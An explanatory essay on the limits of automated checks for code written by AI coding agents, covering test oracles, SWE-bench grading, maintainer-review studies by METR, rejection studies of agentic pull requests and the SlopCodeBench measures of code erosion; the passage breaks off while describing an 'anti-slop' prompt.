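# What Automated Checks Miss in Software Written by AI Agents

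## What can an automated check establish about a program?

Coding agents are AI systems that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a task a person has given them. Developers and researchers judge much of their work with automated checks, which pass or fail code by a fixed rule. The most familiar check is the test, which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Checks take little effort to run, and an agent can run them repeatedly while it works.

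Code can pass every check and still be poor work. It may be hard or risky to change later (maintainability), conflict with how the system is divided into parts (architecture), or be difficult to understand (readability). It may be fast on ten records but far too slow on ten million (performance). It may also do what the request said but miss something the requester wanted and never wrote down (unstated intent). For some of these problems, a check is possible but nobody has written it. For others, it is doubtful that anyone could write an adequate one. People often confuse these two situations, though they call for different remedies.

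### One function, written twice

Suppose a shop wants to remove repeated addresses from its mailing list. Ann@example.org and ann@example.org should count as the same person, and the shop wants to keep whichever spelling came first. A programmer would write a function for this, a small named piece of program that takes something in and hands something back. Here is one way to do it, in the language Python:

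```python
def same_form(email: str) -> str:
    return email.lower()

def clean_list(emails: list[str]) -> list[str]:
    seen: set[str] = set()
    kept: list[str] = []
    for email in emails:
        if same_form(email) not in seen:
            seen.add(same_form(email))
            kept.append(email)
    return kept
```

This "lookup version" goes down the list once. It puts each address into lower case, looks that form up in a store of earlier ones, and keeps the address only if the store does not contain it. The "pairwise version" goes back to the top of the list for every address and compares it with each earlier one:

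```python
def clean_list(e: list[str]) -> list[str]:
    r = []
    for i in range(len(e)):
        f = 0
        for j in range(i):
            if e[j].lower() == e[i].lower():
                f = 1
        if f == 0:
            r.append(e[i])
    return r
```

A test for this function might call it with three addresses, ann@example.org, bob@example.org and Ann@example.org, and check that it returns only the first two. Another might call it with an empty list and check that it returns an empty list. Both versions pass a small test suite made up of these two tests.

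A type checker reads a program without running it. In each version, the notes in the line that begins `def clean_list` declare that the function takes a list of pieces of text and returns another. The type checker confirms that every use fits this declaration, so it would reject a line elsewhere that gave the function the number 42. It would accept a function that returned the list with all its duplicates, because that is also a list of text.

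Type checking is one form of static analysis, which means inspecting code for faults or patterns without running it. Other static analyzers check for a wider range of problems. A typical question, according to a lecture at the University of Bern, is whether a program sets all its variables (the named slots that hold values) before it reads them. Both versions of the function do. A stricter analyzer might flag the one-letter names in the pairwise version if a rule about names were turned on.

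Both versions pass the checks, but most programmers would prefer the lookup version. It is easier to follow, because its names describe what they hold, and it is far faster on long lists. The pairwise version makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n addresses, which is three for three addresses but about 500 billion for a million. At ten million comparisons a second, that takes nearly fourteen hours, while the lookup version needs a few seconds at most.

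Suppose the shop then asks the program to ignore stray spaces around an address. The programmer changes one line in the lookup version, inside `same_form`, but has to make the change twice in the pairwise version, once on each side of the comparison. If the programmer forgets one side, both tests will still pass, because neither contains a space.

The two versions return the same list for every possible input, so no number of tests that check only the returned list can tell them apart.

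### Where the expected answer comes from

Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University break a test down into an input, the program, the observed behaviour, an oracle and an outcome. The oracle is whatever defines the correct behaviour. In the mailing-list tests, it is the answer the programmer typed in.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) surveyed 694 publications on ways to determine what a program should do. They define the test oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Computers have become good at generating inputs, but a person or some other source still has to supply the expected output.

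They define a test oracle D as a partial function that maps what is done to a program, and what is observed in response, to true or false. "Partial" means that D may not return a value for some cases. They also define an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which is always right. D is sound if everything it accepts is truly correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is truly correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). In general an oracle cannot be both, and nobody can know G except in trivial cases. The two mailing-list tests check only two of infinitely many inputs, so a function that stored those two answers and returned rubbish for every other input would pass.

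Barr and colleagues sort the sources of oracles by what a tester has available. If there is a formal specification, a program can check behaviour against it. Without one, a tester can sometimes derive a partial oracle, for instance from an earlier version of the program or from a relation that must hold between results. For example, cleaning an already clean list should change nothing, and a tester can check that on a list of any length without knowing the correct output for it. Some oracles need almost no knowledge of the program. A crash, for instance, is nearly always a fault, except in a tool whose purpose is to find crashes.

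When none of these can settle whether an output is correct, a person has to look at it and decide. That person may draw on informal expectations and knowledge of the field that no document contains. The work is slow, especially when the inputs are random strings instead of recognisable data. Barr and colleagues allow that a human oracle could count as both sound and complete if one takes correctness to be a subjective human assessment. This is roughly the case for a request with unstated wishes behind it, because the work is right when the person who asked for it would agree that it is.

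Their definition of an observation includes running time and power consumption as well as output, so a test need not be limited to returned values. A tester could time `clean_list`, and the pairwise version would fail a strict enough limit.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects many oracles from the work of human developers. The benchmark draws on GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code. Users file issues there to report faults or request features. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before they merge it into the project. Good pull requests often include tests.

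The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran those tests before and after applying the human developer's fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

An AI system then receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests that will grade it. It produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to change, and the grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

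- Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the human fix. They show whether the patch dealt with the issue. Every task has at least one, and 40% have two or more.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and must go on passing. They guard against a patch that cures one fault and causes another. The median task runs 51 tests beyond the fail-to-pass ones.

The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and all of these tests pass. In the mailing-list example, the issue might read "customers who type a capital letter get our newsletter twice". The three-address test would be fail-to-pass and the empty-list test would be pass-to-pass. A patch containing either version of the function would count as resolving the task.

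The tests don't check how a patch works, and this is partly deliberate. Jimenez and colleagues wanted to allow solutions that differ from the human one. They removed tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the human fix had introduced, because no one could guess the names from the issue. This seems a fair way to grade whether someone has fixed a bug, but we learn very little from a high score about how well the fix fits into the project.

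The pass-to-pass tests do not include a project's full test suite. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that grading runs only the tests in the files that the human developer's test changes touched. A patch can therefore break something that the full suite would have caught, and they cite work by Wang and colleagues in which this happened. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) notes that the original SWE-bench set contains vague issues and misleading tests, which is why human annotators screened the subset of 500 tasks that makes up SWE-bench Verified.

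The tasks in the Verified subset are also mostly small. Annotators estimated that around 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and Brand and Denain report that 87% are bug fixes. Such tasks seldom require decisions about the structure of a system. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, lists later benchmarks that add other programming languages, issues with images, whole new features and longer tasks.

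### What "quality" covers

The current edition of the standard ISO/IEC 25010, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), lists nine characteristics of software quality: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Most of what SWE-bench's tests establish belongs under functional suitability. The tests cover only part of that characteristic, because its definition covers "stated and implied needs", and the implied needs include unstated intent.

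The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024) defines maintainability, in wording unchanged from the international text, as the capability of a product "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". It has five parts: modularity, analysability, reusability, modifiability and testability. Modularity, the capability to keep a change in one component from affecting others, is the standard's closest equivalent to architecture. Analysability, which includes how well someone can judge the effects of an intended change or find the parts to modify, is the closest equivalent to readability. The standard covers performance on large inputs in two places, as capacity under performance efficiency and as scalability under flexibility.

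One table in the standard shows whom each of the nine characteristics affects. Maintainability is the only one marked as affecting a single group, the people who carry out maintenance. It is not marked for primary users, who use the system to do their own work. A test is in much the same position as a primary user, because it supplies input and checks the output. Both the customers on the shop's mailing list and the test suite would get the same newsletters from either version.

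The standard also distinguishes three kinds of measurement. Static analysis and other forms of inspection measure internal properties of the code. Tests measure the external behaviour of a running system. Quality in use can be measured only when people work with the product, in real or simulated conditions. Internal measures can help predict the other two, but the predictions can be wrong. Much of the difficulty with maintainability and readability comes from having to rely on such predictions.

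### Rice's theorem is a different limit

By Rice's theorem, if a question concerns what programs compute, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

Brown University lecture slides give the proof informally, and it applies to the mailing-list example. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it cleans lists correctly. For any program D, we could build a new program that first runs D and then does the work of the lookup version. The new program cleans lists correctly if D finishes, and never starts cleaning if D runs for ever. We could therefore use the checker to tell whether D finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

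Analyzers deal with the theorem by approximating. An analyzer can report either "this program definitely finishes" or "this program might not", and always be right when it reports "definitely", but it will then raise false alarms about some programs that are fine. An analyzer can also be designed to miss some real faults so that it raises fewer false alarms. *False positives our enemies but maybe your friends*, a post by the analyzer maker SonarSource, separates rules that need only a program's text (does it use a certain command?) from rules that depend on its behaviour (can this piece of text ever be empty?). The theorem applies to the behavioural rules, but analyzers that check them are still useful.

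The theorem does not apply to readability or maintainability. As a Wellesley College lecture stresses, it covers properties of what a machine computes, not properties of the machine itself. The two versions of `clean_list` compute the same thing, so any property the theorem covers must hold for both or for neither, yet one version is easier to read and change. A computer can easily count one-letter names or repeated expressions, but there is no agreed rule for deciding from such counts whether code is clear.

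Performance is less clear-cut, because theorists have extended results of this kind to some properties of how a program runs, including how its running time grows. In practice this matters little for the shop, which needs to know about one function rather than have a procedure that works for every program. Timing that function on a million addresses would give the answer.

An automated check cannot establish that a program meets an intent nobody has stated. Even a checker that could decide any question about a program's behaviour, which is impossible, would need someone to specify the question.

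### Four reasons a check misses a quality

The simplest reason automated checks miss a problem is that nobody wrote a test for it. A test with a million addresses and a one-minute limit would have distinguished the two versions, but no one at the shop thought of it. This reason probably explains more missed problems than people expect. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned demands from real code reviews into tests, and 221 of 644 patches that had passed the functional tests failed the new ones.

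Some checks are possible but take a lot of computing resources or give noisy results. The million-address test needs a large file and a good deal of machine time, and the time it measures varies with whatever else the machine is running. A tight time limit will fail good code when the machine is busy, but loosening it will let slow code through. According to course notes on program analysis from the University of Central Florida, people stop paying attention to a tool whose alarms are too often false.

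The answers to other questions depend on information outside the code. The pairwise version is fast enough if the shop will always have 300 subscribers, but the function doesn't show how long the list will get. The shop may also require all its programs to use the login page's definition of "the same address", and both versions would break that rule. Or the owner may prefer to keep the newest spelling of an address instead of the oldest, but not have mentioned it.

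Finally, some qualities depend on how easy the program will be to change and read in the future. The pairwise version makes no extra work for the shop until the shop wants to ignore stray spaces and has to make the edit in two places. That work doesn't exist yet when the check runs, so the check has to measure a stand-in such as length, nesting or repetition.

Most of the five qualities escape for more than one of these reasons:

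| Quality | Nobody wrote the check | Costly or noisy to run | Knowledge outside the code | Future changes and readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | Limits on repetition or length | Having someone make a later change and recording the effort | Which changes are likely | The main reason |
| Architecture | Rules on which part may use which | – | The main reason: why the parts divide as they do | Whether the division suits later features |
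| Readability | Rules on names and layout | Timing readers, who differ a lot | What the team already knows | The main reason |
| Performance | The main reason: a test at realistic size | Often as important: large data, unsteady timings | How much data will arrive | Growth in use |
| Unstated intent | Cases the requester would have listed if asked | – | The main reason | – |

Problems can move from one category in this table to another. Once the owner writes down that the list may reach a million addresses, or that the login page's rule applies everywhere, what was outside knowledge becomes an ordinary missing check that someone can write. Performance and a fair amount of architecture can probably be handled this way. Unstated intent can be turned into checks one wish at a time, but no one can know whether the list of wishes is complete. Maintainability and readability are harder to convert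 because writing more rules produces more stand-ins, and only experiments with later changes and actual readers can show how closely a stand-in tracks the real difficulty of changing or reading the code.

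## How much test-passing agent work do expert reviewers reject, and why?

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked project maintainers whether they would merge patches that had already passed SWE-bench's tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of such patches, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers. However, a good part of those rejections seem to come from faults that better tests could have caught.

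### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from runs that Epoch AI, another research organisation, had already made with OpenAI's GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models.

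The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the tests, according to METR's counts for each model. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether valid patches were failing the tests. Those 31 patches covered 27 issues, and a valid patch had failed on only one of them. METR therefore assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

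The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as they stood when each issue was open. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and rated from 0 to 100% how close it was to something they would merge. METR did not tell them which patches came from humans, but they may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code often has recognisable patterns and the human patches were already part of their projects.

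The review differed from normal practice in two ways. Projects usually have continuous integration, which automatically runs tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR couldn't keep this working on the old copies of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. Overlooking missing tests made the review more lenient than usual. The lack of continuous integration may have made it harsher, since maintainers could reject a patch for style faults that a tool would normally have flagged and the contributor would have fixed before review.

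### Maintainers reject human patches too

Strict reviewers reject some good code. To measure how much, METR included 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them but thought the rest were close. The human patches averaged about 90% progress, and around 85% of them scored 80% or more, so much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches.

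METR adjusts for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The maintainers' acceptance rates averaged 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below (standard error 2.7) after it. We can estimate the underlying averages from these two gaps. The adjustment divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, so if m is the average share the maintainers accepted, m ÷ 0.68 − m equals the 10.7-point difference between the gaps, which puts m at about 23%. So the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and the maintainers would have merged about 23% as submitted, or 33% after the adjustment. That is about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests, or nearly six in ten after the adjustment.

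The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A baseline of 55% would adjust the 34% to 62%, while a baseline of 81% would adjust it to 42%. The method also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good agent patch as a good human one. If they recognised some of the human patches and approved them with little scrutiny, the baseline is too high and the agents look worse than they should.

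Still, the gap is too large for this to explain, and it appeared in all three projects: 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the project and how much from the reviewer. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The agents' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores.

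### Why the maintainers said no

METR gave the maintainers three categories for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" meant the patch did not properly fix the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant it damaged something else in the project. "Code quality" covered verbose code, poor style and failure to follow the project's standards.

The first two categories concern what the program does. When a maintainer spots a bug in a patch that passed, someone could usually write a test for it, and some of those tests may already exist in the part of the project's suite that SWE-bench doesn't run. Most of the hard-to-check qualities fall under code quality, though a style checker could have caught some of those faults too. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how much agent work fails on qualities that no automated check could measure.

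On the other hand, poor code quality was probably more common than its share of the rejections suggests, because METR sorted each rejected patch by its primary reason. A patch that was both broken and unreadable would normally count as broken.

The mix of reasons also changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, maintainers also found core-function failures in more of the patches that had passed the tests.
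- Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The progress was in what went wrong, as many failures moved from failing the tests to having only poor code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly through better code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

As agents get better at writing working code, we would expect a larger share of rejections to be about quality, because more patches can be faulted only for quality. Opus 4's results fit that pattern, while Sonnet 4.5's suggest that quality can improve too.

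### Whether the gap is growing

The evidence on the trend is much weaker. METR estimated that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. That is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. For scikit-learn, the estimate had the opposite sign.

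METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing successfully.

| Model | Test-passing patches | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
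| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These numbers are rough, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extend its curves beyond the data. METR is confident that horizons based on the tests are much longer than those based on maintainers' judgments, but it draws no conclusion about whether the two are growing at different speeds.

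The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argued that merge rates had not risen since early 2025. It used leave-one-out cross-validation, which hides one model at a time, fits a line to the others and measures how well that line predicts the hidden model's merge rate. A steady upward slope had an error score of 0.0129, a single step up followed by a flat line had 0.0117, and a completely flat line had the lowest error, 0.0100.

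This doesn't show much, because with only five models, each fit rests on four points. A flat line can do better in such a comparison even when there is a real upward slope, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. The writer's further conclusion that language models had not improved at programming for over a year doesn't follow, since more patches were passing the tests over the same period and the reasons for rejection had become less serious.

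Commenters on the copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong raised two further objections. The sample mixes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with the larger Opus, which could hide a trend among the top models. It also stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where several commenters had noticed a clear jump. Entropic Thoughts accepted there might have been one, but knew of no measurement of later models as careful as METR's. The exact acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to newer agents.

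METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human developer usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the quality problems. The requested changes may also take little work, but the March study doesn't measure how long they would have taken.

### An earlier study of larger changes

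METR had estimated repair time in an earlier, smaller study, its August 2025 *Research Update*. The study used 18 tasks from METR's trial of how AI tools affect experienced developers' speed. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.

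METR staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, one per task, and looked for five types of failure. Four had passed the tests, but none was fit to merge without changes.

| Type of failure | Among the 11 that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests written | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
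| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

Every pull request had at least three of these problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original developer took for the whole task. METR describes these estimates as rough and subjective, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

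In one example, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting characters, such as some emoji, that a computer stores as several codes. Its patch passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent had written its own code to count characters when the library already had a function for that, and it had added unnecessary type checks. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewers thought all of this would take 15 minutes to fix.

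In another task, the agent wrote a function that applies an operation to every item in a list and then returns the list, while the human version returns nothing. Neither the instructions nor the tests specified which was right.

Automated tools could have caught some of these failures. They can detect formatting and type errors, and the agent was instructed to run the project's style checks if there were any. Tools can also measure test coverage and detect missing documentation. A rule to detect code that duplicates what the library already does is much harder to write, but only two of the four patches that passed had this problem.

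About half of the test-passing work was fit to merge in the March study and none in the August study, where the human changes were much longer, averaging more than 500 lines against about 17, according to METR. But the studies differed in too many other ways to conclude that agents do worse as changes get longer. The August reviewers were METR's own staff, knew they were reading an agent's work, and counted missing tests and documentation against it. The August study also had no human baseline and used one model in two projects with very high standards. Lines of code aren't a clean measure of difficulty either, since the core of the human solution to the emoji task is about forty lines and much of the rest is supporting material.

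The August sample is also very small. Even if reviewers accepted 40% of such patches on average, about the unadjusted rate in the later study, they would reject four in a row about one time in eight. Longer changes may well be harder to get merged because they give reviewers more to object to, but testing this would require the same reviewers to judge long and short changes by the same model.

### What reviewers find in human code

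Reviewers of human-written code also spend most of their effort on non-functional problems. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 371 findings from 23 reviews by student groups. A functional defect may make the program fail when it runs, while an evolvability defect makes code harder to understand or change, more error-prone, or less consistent with standards.

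About 75% of the findings were evolvability defects. Leaving out false alarms, the share was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. Mäntylä and Lassenius classed a defect as functional when they were unsure and could not ask the code's author, so the true share may be slightly higher. At the company, 55% of the evolvability defects concerned structure, such as functionality in the wrong place, about a third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and only about a tenth concerned layout.

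The developers had tested this code at least briefly before the review, which makes it a fair comparison with METR's test-passing patches. In both cases, testing had already removed some functional defects, though about a fifth of the company's findings were still functional defects.

*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes made during review, rather than the review comments. Of over 30 open-source projects that claimed to review all their code, the study found only two that did: ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Maintainability accounted for 81% and 75% of the changes in two samples from ConQAT, and 69% in GROMACS. Edits to code comments were the most common kind of change, at about 20%. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, by Bird and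 Bacchelli, found that developers and managers at Microsoft mainly want reviews to catch defects, but that the reviews are less about defects than they expect.

These figures are shares of review findings, though, while METR counted rejections. One serious bug can block a merge, while a dozen remarks about names may only take a few minutes to fix. In ConQAT, code authors acted on more than 90% of reviewers' suggestions. So we can't infer from the three-quarters figure that three-quarters of METR's rejections were about quality. It does show that reviewers routinely ask for things that tests don't cover, and that they did so long before agents wrote code.

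### Rejections in live projects

The maintainers in METR's study made hypothetical decisions, but the AIDev dataset records real ones, on pull requests that agents submitted to GitHub projects in 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 of these pull requests, all from projects with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Maintainers had merged 71% of them, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex.

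This rate measures something different from METR's, though it looks far better. The agents in AIDev could revise their work after feedback, and many of their tasks, such as documentation, were easier to get merged. Maintainers accepted 84% of the documentation work. Projects also set very different standards. One of the LessWrong commenters merges everything automatically on a one-person project and deals with the problems later.

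The live data also includes many pull requests that failed automated checks, so we can't use it to calculate how often maintainers reject work that passed. Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

Several teams have read samples of the rejected pull requests to find out why maintainers closed them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only those that a person had commented on. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares five agents with human developers. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers only bug fixes by four agents. Maintainers had rejected 46% of those agents' fixes.

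| Study | Rejected pull requests sampled | No clear reason, or no real review | Other common reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% | Duplicate work 23%, failed checks 17%, incorrect code 3% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33% | Clear failure by the agent 36%, workflow reasons such as duplicates or inactivity 31% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 by agents, 109 by humans | 69% for agents, 62% for humans | For agents: replaced by another solution 9%, inactivity 8% |
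| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49% | Inactivity 17%, failure of the agent itself 8%, failed checks 7%, incorrect fix 6% |

The share of rejections without a stated reason varies so much partly because the teams chose their samples and defined their categories differently. But it is large in all four studies, and nearly as large for human developers as for agents. Many of the stated reasons have nothing to do with the code, such as that someone else had already fixed the problem or that a program closed the pull request after it sat untouched. A rejection in this data is therefore weak evidence that the work was bad.

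Nakashima and colleagues recorded a poor design choice as the reason for only 0.9% of the rejected agent pull requests, compared with 5.5% of the rejected human ones. I wouldn't conclude that agents make fewer design mistakes, because the human figure rests on six cases, and when maintainers close an agent's work without comment, there is no record of what they thought of its design.

Some of the agent work that maintainers accepted also needed repairs. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 agent pull requests that maintainers had merged. In 28 of them the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28 the reviewers changed the code themselves. These repairs commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of the automated checks and the project's conventions, and less often with the core function.

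## Does code written by agents become harder to change?

A reviewer who rejects working code as hard to maintain is predicting that future changes will be difficult. Researchers have started to test such predictions by having agents or developers make the next change. Code becomes more tangled when agents keep extending their own work. In a controlled comparison, agents were about five percentage points less likely to complete a task when they built on agent code instead of human code. However, the standard measures of tangled code explain very little of that difference, and a trial with human developers found no significant slowdown.

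### What the usual metrics count

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. For simple code, it equals the number of loops and `if` statements plus one. In the mailing-list example, the lookup version of `clean_list` has one loop and one `if`, so it scores 3. The pairwise version has two of each and scores 5.

Cognitive complexity, a newer measure by G. Ann Campbell, also penalises nesting. Each loop or `if` adds one point, plus another for every level of nesting around it. The lookup version still scores 3, but the pairwise version scores 8, mainly because it has an `if` inside a loop inside another loop.

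Duplication metrics measure the share of lines that repeat other code. Detection tools generally look for repeated lines or blocks, so they would probably miss the repetition that doubled the shop's work in the pairwise version, because both copies are on the same line.

Other metrics, such as the number of lines or the number of operators and values (Halstead volume), measure the code's size. All of these metrics are easy to compute, but they measure the effort of a future change only indirectly. For example, a function that chooses between twenty commands with twenty `if` statements has a cyclomatic complexity of 21, but adding another command to it may take a minute.

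### Agents that have to live with their own design

In SWE-bench, an agent makes one change to a project that humans designed, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent writes a program for the first checkpoint, then receives new requirements at each later one and has to extend its own program to meet them.

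In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function will have a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints.

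The requirements describe only what a user or another program would observe, so the agent decides how to organise the code. It sees some examples but none of the tests. It starts each checkpoint with no record of the previous conversation, so it has to infer its earlier decisions from the code.

Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates:

- The strict rate requires the program to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints.
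- The isolated rate leaves out the earlier checkpoints' tests.
- The core rate counts only tests of behaviour that the requirements state or show explicitly.

None of the 15 models tested passed every checkpoint of any problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate (14.8%) and the highest isolated rate (28.1%), while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core rate (67.3%). The strict rate is low partly by design, because a mistake at one checkpoint can make the program fail every later one.

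Performance also got worse as the problems went on. Across the models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose to 2.2 times its starting level. Both trends are consistent with the code becoming harder to change, but later requirements may simply be harder, and a larger program costs more to read even if it is well organised. To separate these explanations, the benchmark would have to give agents the same late checkpoint on top of well-structured code, which it doesn't do.

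### How erosion works

To measure the code itself, Orlanski and colleagues define structural erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They first give each function f a "mass", where CC is its cyclomatic complexity:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

They then divide the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10 by the mass of all functions. The square root keeps long but simple functions from dominating the result. Suppose a program has three functions:

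| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 100 | 24 × 10 = 240 |
| B | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only A is above the threshold, so erosion is 240 ÷ 282, or 0.85.

Because erosion depends on a threshold, splitting up a function can greatly change the score. Function A contains 23 decisions. If a programmer split it into three functions with complexities of 9, 9 and 8, the program would still make the same 23 decisions, but its erosion would fall from 0.85 to zero. It would fall by the same amount whether the split made the program much easier to change or just spread one tangled procedure over three places.

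Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines. The agent had dropped the library and written the same pair of branches by hand for each of seven options, without moving the repeated logic into its own function.

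The benchmark's other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of attempts. Nearly all of the growth came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%.

Training may be one reason agents write so much. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, cites research that found reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, favoured longer answers. It also cites a bias in a popular training algorithm that makes responses longer, especially wrong ones. Neither line of research examined code quality directly, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

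### Is human code any better?

Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measurements on 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 changes from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

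Popularity made little difference: hobby projects with under 100 stars averaged 0.33 for erosion, and projects with over 10,000 stars averaged 0.37.

I put more weight on the levels in this table than on the growth rates. A "step" for an agent is a whole set of new features, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled changes, which could contain almost any amount of work. The verbosity comparison may miss some of human programmers' bad habits, because the researchers based some of their patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write.

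In the standard prompt, the researchers ask the agent for a program that fully meets the specification and add, "That is all you need to do." An agent that writes ugly code has arguably followed those instructions, so they also tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which lists things to avoid, such as heavy nesting, needless checks and very large functions.

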